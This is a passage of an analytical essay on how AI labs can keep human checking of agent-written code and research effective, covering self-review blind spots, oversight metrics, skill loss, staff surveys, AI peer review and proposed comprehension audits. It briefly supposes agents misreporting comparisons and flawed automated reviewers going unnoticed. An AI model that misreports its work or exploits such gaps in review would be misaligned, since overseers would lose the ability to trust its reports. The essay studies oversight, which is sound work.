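An automated reviewer can read code that a busy person would skip. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes one that found a hidden fault in existing code next to a change, where a person scanning the change would have been unlikely to look. A review costs $15 to $25 on average, far less than two hours of a researcher's time. Anthropic was advertising a product and presumably chose a flattering example, but automated review plainly has an advantage over a person who is skimming after reviewing dozens of other changes that week.

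Anthropic estimates that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai failures. That estimate is harder to apply to agents' work, because Anthropic attributes the code in the test to its engineers, so Claude seems to have been reviewing mostly human-written code. When Claude reviews code that Claude wrote, it may miss a bug because it shares the misunderstanding that caused it.

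Suppose, using invented figures, that a model's code contains 100 errors and the model can recognise only 50 of them. Each time the same model reviews the code, it finds 80% of the recognisable errors that remain. The first review finds 40 errors and leaves 60. The second finds eight and leaves 52. Further reviews can never reduce the number below 50.

A different model might also find 40% of errors overall but be equally likely to find any of them. If it did the second review, it would find 24 of the remaining 60 errors and leave 36. It is no better than the first model on average, but it helps because it misses different errors.

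paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, points out that every automated reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is Claude. In this developer's own records, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. This fits the idea of a blind spot, but a fresh review by Claude might have found many of the same bugs. The developer may also have sought a second opinion mainly on changes that seemed risky. A fair test would give the same changes to both models and have someone confirm which bugs were real.

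Using a different model to check the work doesn't help if both models start from the same flawed instructions. Our researcher might ask an agent to compare two data mixtures and forget to say that both models must train for the same number of steps. The agent writes code that follows her request, and a second agent confirms that it does. A colleague would be more likely to ask about the training steps.

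*From Peer Review to Self-Review* points out that when developers review work together with their agents, the person who framed the task and directed the agent must also decide whether its assumptions are sound. This is quicker than asking a colleague, who first has to work out what changed and why, but a colleague's review is independent partly because the colleague is unfamiliar with the work.

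### What an impressive result can leave out

In Anthropic's experiment on supervising a strong model with a weak one, agents closed 97% of a performance gap and two researchers closed 23%. These percentages come from the formula

gap closed = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the weak model alone scored 60 and the strong model trained on correct answers scored 80, the agents would have scored 79.4 and the researchers 64.6.

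The 97% is a remarkable result, and the agents designed every experiment themselves. But someone who reran their code and got 97% again could still draw the wrong conclusion. The method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people could learn that only by trying it on them. The Friday researcher has a similar problem. A data mixture that helps a small model may not help the large one her lab plans to train, and checking the code would not reveal this.

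The gap between the agents' 97% and the two researchers' 23% doesn't measure how much better the agents are per hour of work. The researchers worked for about a week, which would be roughly 80 hours between them if they kept normal hours, while the agents ran for a combined 800 hours. The agents' result is no less useful for that to a lab that can pay for 800 hours.

Careless checking can make an agent's record look better to one researcher, and it could make a whole lab's figures look better too. Anthropic reported, as evidence that Claude's code works, that staff had corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year. It also reported that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. A separate Claude model counted a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted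 without needing correction.

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 30% of sessions. If users notice 80% of the mistakes, they correct the agent in 24% of sessions. If they get busier and notice only half, they correct it in 15%. The agent would seem to have improved although it makes as many mistakes as before. The Claude judge might detect some of the errors that users miss, but it could also miss the same errors as the agent. Reduced scrutiny is very unlikely to explain most of a 50-point rise. A rise that large is consistent with how much the models have improved on other tests. But a lab deciding how far to relax its checks would need a measure that doesn't depend on how carefully people already check.

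### Losing the ability to check

People who stop reading code may eventually find it harder to judge. Bodkin and colleagues trace this concern to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because people lose abilities they no longer use. Yet they are still expected to take over when something goes wrong, which is often when the work is hardest.

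In more recent randomised experiments, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some of them with AI assistance. According to Bodkin's team, using AI impaired people's understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and on average it didn't make them significantly more efficient.

Participants were randomly assigned to use AI, so the difference can't be due to weaker programmers choosing to rely on it. The experiments show that people who used AI learned less, but they don't show that experienced researchers forget what they know. The finding applies most directly to new staff who have never written a training loop by hand, and perhaps to senior staff when agents build something with unfamiliar tools. A researcher with fifteen years of experience may keep her general judgement for a long time while knowing very little about her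 own project's code.

Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) found something closer to the loss of ownership that Selsam describes. People who relied on AI to write essays were less mentally engaged, remembered less of what they had written and felt less ownership of it. The effect might be smaller at a lab, because a research project matters much more to a researcher than an essay written for an experiment matters to its writer.

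Loss of skill would also make skipping checks more reasonable, since a researcher who is out of practice catches fewer errors in the same time. She would then check less and get even less practice. This could happen to a researcher who isn't overloaded, though overload would start it sooner.

Reviewing code also helps people understand each other's work, which Wang lists as the second purpose of review, after finding faults. When one person writes a change and another reviews it, at least two people should know roughly how it works, but nobody may know if an agent writes it and other agents approve it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reported the team's claim that no one keeps a complete mental model of the program, and described one change that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

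People had trouble keeping track of large programs long before AI, and a team can manage if each part has someone who understands it. The Claude Code team's claim would be more worrying if it were also true of the individual parts.

### Staff opinion as safety evidence

Labs also use their staff's impressions of a model as evidence of how dangerous it is. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey of employees who used Opus 4.6.

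METR reviewed this part of the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing of the questions and the lack of detail in the answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions, a problem also seen in the developers who thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

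A small sample is a serious weakness when the worrying answer is rare. If 20 people answered and none thought a model could do a researcher's job, the true share among all staff who think so could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, assuming a random sample). A larger survey would fix that, but it wouldn't help if most employees were mistaken in the same way.

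METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion anyway because its own tests, and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any important field, suggested that the model couldn't. METR also objected that the argument left out the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could fully automate it. This objection looked more important by late 2026, since METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at nearly twice the historical rate.

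The opinions of staff who use a model every day are worth collecting because they know things that a standard test can miss, such as whether it gives up on messy problems. But they could overestimate the model if they only skim an agent's results, or underestimate it if they are too busy to try it on anything hard. It would be useful to ask respondents in these surveys how much of the model's recent work they had checked themselves, and to report the careful checkers' answers separately.

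### Overloaded reviewers at AI conferences

Peer reviewers at AI conferences also have more work than they can comfortably read. Submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, rose from 3,422 in 2022 to 11,672 in 2025, according to *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). The reviewers are volunteers with short deadlines, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier research describing increasingly common fatigue, frequent delays and inconsistent scrutiny.

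Many reviewers seem to have had AI write their reviews. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) analysed all 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. A detection program had classified 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI, so most of these reviewers were probably not breaking a rule.

The AI-written reviews were less useful for telling accepted papers from rejected ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the better average score about 82% of the time with human reviews and 71% of the time with AI reviews. The gap may be partly because the people making the decisions gave less weight to reviews that looked AI-written.

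Baumann and colleagues also generated their own AI reviews of 60 papers. The AI reviewers' scores correlated much more strongly with each other (0.49) than with human scores (0.15). When another AI model rewrote the papers without improving the science, the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. An editor who saw three AI reviews agree might feel confident, but because the AI reviewers share blind spots, the second and third would have added little independent evidence.

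AI can improve reviewing when it supplements a person's work. A randomised trial at ICLR 2025, covering more than 20,000 reviews, tested a tool that suggested improvements to reviews people had already submitted. About a quarter of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, and the revised versions were clearer and more informative. At AAAI 2026, people preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, although the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors themselves and to exaggerate minor problems.

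Some reviewers used AI even after promising not to. ICML 2026, another leading conference, let authors choose whether their reviewers could use it. The organisers put hidden marks in the papers to detect AI use, and found that about 1% of all reviews broke a no-AI rule that the reviewer had explicitly accepted. They rejected 497 papers as a result. This roughly fits the overload claim, since the reviewers had a heavy load, a deadline and a task that few people would see them do. But the hidden marks couldn't show why reviewers used AI, and some may have had plenty of time and simply disliked reviewing.

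## What keeps checking effective when people are short of time?

A researcher with two hours to do six hours of checks will skip most of them, however careful she means to be. A lab could try to change how she uses the two hours or give her more time for each result. Changing her habits is cheaper, and psychologists have spent decades testing ways to do it, though seldom on people with a long queue of other work.

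### Making people answer for the result

People sometimes check more when they expect to have to justify what they did. *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making* (Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu, 2012) describes an experiment in which students flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid. The experimenters made some students, but not others, feel accountable for their speed, accuracy or overall performance. Those who felt accountable for accuracy or overall performance verified the aid's prompts more often and made fewer omission and commission errors. They responded as quickly as the others despite the extra checks.

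The report mentions no such benefit for students who had to answer for speed. A lab that ranks its researchers by how many experiments they finish is holding them accountable for something close to speed, so it shouldn't expect more checking. The students also needed only a glance at a gauge to check, and feeling accountable may not be enough to make a researcher spend two hours on a check on a Friday.

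Professional pilots were harder to influence. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told one group of pilots that their use of the automated systems would be monitored and that they would be interviewed afterwards about their decisions. For the other group, the researchers switched off the monitors, turned the camera away and said that the data-collection computer had broken down. The two groups' performance did not differ significantly. But pilots who said afterwards that they had felt accountable, regardless of group, checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer omission errors.

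Mosier and colleagues conclude that people have to internalise accountability, and that an airline's culture should support this. They may be right, but the pilots weren't randomly assigned to feel accountable. Conscientious people may feel more responsible and also check more. If so, a lab would get further by hiring conscientious people than by trying to change its culture. Airline pilots may also feel so responsible already that one more observer adds little.

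### Adding a second person

Skitka's report *Automation* describes a test of several simple remedies on 144 students. They used the same kind of flight simulator, 48 alone and the rest in pairs. Some learned that they could verify the aid's prompts, others learned that they had to, and a third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" also appeared with every prompt.

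The aid failed to announce six events, and students missed an average of 1.85 of them. None of the partner, the training or the "Verify" label made a significant difference. The aid also gave six wrong prompts. Students with the ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of these, and those who had to verify followed 3.31. Students who had learned about the errors followed 2.59, or 43%, and were the only group to do significantly better.

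Surprisingly, a partner didn't help. If two people each independently miss 31% of events, both should miss only about 10% (0.31 × 0.31). But the partner also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, and each may have relied on the other to watch the gauges. A lab that requires approvals from two busy people could easily get the same result. The second approval would probably help more if the lab gave that person time to do it and a separate part of the work to check.

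The life-support experiments showed that letting people see the aid fail is more promising than telling them it can. A lab could plant an occasional error in agents' results and tell reviewers afterwards whether they caught it. This would take little of the reviewers' time, but somebody would have to invent realistic errors and make sure none reached a real model.

### Comprehension audits

In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, in which auditors test whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. Each audit covers one contribution, defined as work that changes the lab's products or beliefs, such as a new training dataset or a completed experiment and its conclusion. Our researcher's recommendation about the data mixture would count as a contribution, even if agents did nearly all the work.

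The auditors, ideally outsiders with long-term access to the lab, choose a contribution either at random or because it is important or there are signs that nobody read it closely. They study the code, results and records without telling the people responsible, then call a meeting at short notice.

The meeting resembles the oral examination for a doctorate and lasts perhaps 90 minutes. The contributors explain what they did, why they did it and how it could fail. They may use an AI assistant to find and display a file, but not to analyse it or to answer for them. They need to understand the design, the code's behaviour and their process thoroughly, and to know the findings well. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole field often can't. At least one contributor has to be able to answer questions on each important point.

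The auditors then grade what the contributors understood when they approved the work, not what they have learned since. If the contributors have a gap in a minor part, they pass on the condition that they fix it by a deadline. After a failure, the lab can't release anything that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the auditors have verified that the team understands it. The team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its permission to release and the lab has to withdraw the affected versions.

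An invented example in the proposal shows why the questions have to be spoken and flexible. A team has built a program that runs many experiments and automatically promotes the best model. Colleagues have reviewed every change, the automated tests all pass, and the team leader explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, he replies that the program leaves it out of the ranking. But the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a run that stopped early could win. Nobody present knows whether that has happened, and the team fails the audit.

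### How many audits are enough

Suppose a share f of a lab's contributions would fail an audit, and the auditors choose n of them at random. Each has a chance of 1 − f of passing. If one outcome tells us nothing about the next, all n pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that 17 audits find at least one failure is 1 − 0.75¹⁷, or about 99%. If only 5% would fail, the chance with 17 audits is 58%, and it takes 90 audits to reach 99%.

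Finding one failure doesn't show how high the failure rate is. A lab with a 5% failure rate would expect about one failure in 17 audits, and a lab with a 25% rate would expect about four. The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only 60%, a true rate of 25% would look like 15%, and the lab would need 29 audits instead of 17.

The number of audits a lab needs doesn't depend on how much work it produces, which suits a lab whose agents keep producing more. But audits affect the contributions they don't examine only by making people expect to be examined, and this effect shrinks as output grows. In the crowded week, the researcher gained 2.8 from the Friday check and gave up 3 to do it. Suppose that skipping it would make her fail any audit, and that she would lose 20 working hours if she failed. If the lab audits 17 of 500 contributions, the threat of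 an audit adds 0.68 to the value of checking, which is enough for her to do it. If it audits 17 of 2,000, the threat adds only 0.17 and she still signs off without checking.

Bodkin's team expects audits to make people check more, and cites an early accountability experiment by Mosier's group. The result with pilots is a reason to doubt this. But the pilots faced only an interview, while a failed audit would delay a release that the whole team wants.

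### Objections to the audits

Audits take a lot of skilled people's time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 audits would need about 1,000 hours from auditors and 150 from lab staff, not counting the time to initially train the auditors and give them access. At roughly 45 auditor hours per contribution, 90 audits in a quarter would occupy about eight full-time auditors, who would need much the same expertise as the researchers labs are already competing to hire.

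The 150 hours are a small commitment for a leading lab, but they don't include the main burden. To be ready for an audit at any time, people would have to read work that they now approve unread. The scheme is meant to make them do this reading, but an overloaded team could fit it in only by producing less or working longer.

A team might also rehearse, since an agent could write a good briefing overnight and someone could learn it well enough to sound convincing for an hour. The short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, and auditors can ask for evidence from the time of the approval. Bodkin's team also wants to protect individuals from punishment, so they have less reason to bluff. This seems sensible, though it removes some of the personal accountability that was supposed to make them check.

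Someone who skipped a check can answer honestly and still pass the audit, because it tests understanding rather than diligence. In a second invented example, an engineer sees a strange result a few days before a release, reruns the test, gets a normal score and reports only that one. She can't justify excluding the first result, but she still passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because she understands what she did. Our researcher might also pass by explaining why leaked test questions matter and admitting that she didn't look for them.

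A lab that halts work after a failed audit loses time to rivals that don't hold audits. Managers could respond by pressing for easier questions or choosing friendlier auditors. Bodkin and colleagues think rules binding all labs would be the strongest protection. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but neither agreement includes testing what staff understand. The proposal also assumes that human understanding is necessary. Someone who expects automated reviewers to become more reliable than people would spend the 1,000 hours improving those reviewers instead.

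### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Software can make people think before they accept an answer, through measures that designers call cognitive forcing functions. For example, one requires people to commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such functions on 199 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that contained less. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of which were wrong.

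In one study, one group answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. A second group had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third saw it only if they clicked a button. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but they didn't eliminate the problem. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited most from these designs.

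The unpopularity is a serious drawback at a lab, where the users can write software and would quickly bypass a screen that annoyed them. A 30-second wait is also unlikely to make a busy researcher think, because with four agents running she would spend it on one of the others.

Committing to an answer first can take too long in research. Choosing a replacement for rice takes a few seconds, but to reach an independent view on a data mixture, a researcher might have to run the comparison herself, which would remove the reason for delegating it. She could instead write down, before opening the agent's summary, how large a gain she expects and what else could produce one. This would take five minutes and might help, since people under time pressure followed wrong advice more often when they saw the advice first, but nobody appears to have tested it on research results.

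Later experiments give less reason for confidence. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing measures on output from a language model. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-generated plan and draft, and planted errors in three. Before judging the draft, participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, questions about what would happen if a step changed, both sets, or neither.

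The group that examined assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and the paper's abstract calls that method the most effective. But after correction for multiple comparisons, that group did significantly better only than the group given "what if" questions, not the group given no questions. In an analysis that accounted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions questions were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions (odds ratio 0.45). Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, although the group given them accepted the most flawed drafts. A lab that chose between such tools based on staff preference could therefore pick the wrong one.

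Demanding more thought can backfire too. Mosier and colleagues describe a study in which people had to think of either two or ten other ways that events could have turned out. Those who thought of two became less inclined to see the real outcome as inevitable, but those asked for ten found the task so difficult that they became more inclined to. If the same is true of research, a form that asks for one or two ways a gain could be false would help more than a long checklist.

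Making a check quicker looks more promising for someone short of time than making her think harder, as the maze experiments suggested. *AI Watchdog* cites another study in which people found it easier to verify and steer a data analysis when the AI divided it into steps and assumptions they could edit. In the Friday example, the report could show both models' training steps side by side and whether anyone had searched for leaked questions. If that cut the check from two hours to half an hour, the time would count as 0.75 in the crowded week, and the check would still be worth 2.8. The report's figures would have to come directly from the training records, since an agent that misunderstood the comparison would probably misreport it too.

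### Shorter shifts without a smaller load

Hospitals have run the best trials of shorter hours. In 2004 Christopher Landrigan and colleagues reported a randomised trial in intensive care units at a Boston hospital. Interns worked either a traditional schedule, in which every other shift lasted 24 hours or more, or one with fewer hours per week and no shifts that long. Observers followed them continuously, and doctors who didn't know which schedule an intern was on rated the incidents. Interns made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100 on the shorter one. Serious diagnostic errors were more than five times as common on the traditional schedule.

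This effect is much worse than in the simulator experiments, where students who had been awake all night checked more. The interns had worked long shifts for weeks, had no alarm for most problems and faced many kinds of task. In those respects they are probably a better guide to an exhausted researcher than the students are. But the trial counted errors of every kind, so it doesn't show whether tired interns checked less or did the work less well.

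A larger trial, which Landrigan's group published in 2020, had the opposite result. It covered six children's intensive care units and compared schedules that included shifts of 24 hours or more with schedules that capped shifts at 16 hours. Resident doctors made 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the shorter schedule and 79 on the longer one. But residents on the shorter schedule had more patients, an average of 8.8 each compared with 6.7. When the researchers adjusted for this, the shorter schedule was no longer associated with more errors.

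With 8.8 patients instead of 6.7, a resident has about 24% less time per patient in each hour on duty, which could easily cancel the benefit of more sleep. The adjustment can't prove that the extra patients were the cause, because nobody assigned patient numbers at random and shorter shifts also mean more handovers between doctors. Results also varied between hospitals, with errors falling at one, staying about the same at two and rising at three.

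A lab could make the same mistake by sending everyone home at six without changing the release date or the list of experiments. In the Friday example, the check takes two hours, which are worth 2 in a quiet week. The check is worth 1.6 to a tired researcher and 2.8 to a rested one. If the shorter week raises the value of each remaining hour from 1 to 1.5, those two hours are worth 3, and even the rested researcher skips the check. She would do it only if the lab also removed some of her other work.

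If the lab removes work, it gets fewer results. Hiring more reviewers would avoid that, but reviewers are scarce and take time to learn a project. The lab could also limit how many agents' results may wait for one person, and start no more agents until she has read some of them. Such a limit would still work in the busiest week because it doesn't depend on her willpower. But it would leave expensive computers idle whenever she fell behind, so managers would be tempted to raise it before every release.

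### A slower pace for every lab

A lab that spends a week checking its results falls a week behind a rival that doesn't. A rule that applied to both could prevent this. For example, if every lab had to wait four weeks between finishing a model and using it for research, a lab could spend one of those weeks checking the model without falling behind, because its rival would be waiting too.

The delay is one of several recent proposals that Bodkin and colleagues describe. Another would cap the computing power that labs may use for research into more capable models, and a third would set checkpoints based on what the models can do. The employees' July statement asked for tools that could make such limits possible.

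The proposed delay would mean researchers give up less by spending an hour on checking, but it wouldn't reduce the number of results they have to check. The proposed cap on computing probably would, because agents can't run experiments without computers. If the researcher who faced 80 changes a week received only 40, her 40 hours of review would allow an hour for each instead of half an hour.

The usual argument against a common limit is that it wouldn't apply to everyone. Axios reported that Scott Bessent, rejecting a pause, said that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". A limit that binds only American companies would leave them under pressure from Chinese ones, and might increase that pressure. How much this matters depends on the size of the lead and the length of the delay. If the American labs were six months ahead, a single four-week delay would use up about a sixth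 of their lead. Repeating the delay for every new model could use up the whole lead, unless slower American research also slowed the rivals who learn from it.

Slower research would delay whatever good the models can do, including better defences against attacks that use AI. A government would need a way to detect violations, and large companies might shape the rules to keep out smaller ones. Labs might rush to finish work before a limit took effect, which would make checking worse for a while.

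A common limit on labs' computing power might not reduce researchers' workload. A lab with less computing power would have more reason to get the most from each experiment, and could fill its staff's time with planning and analysis. But the staff would also have more reason to check their results, because a false one would waste a larger share of the experiments they were allowed to run.
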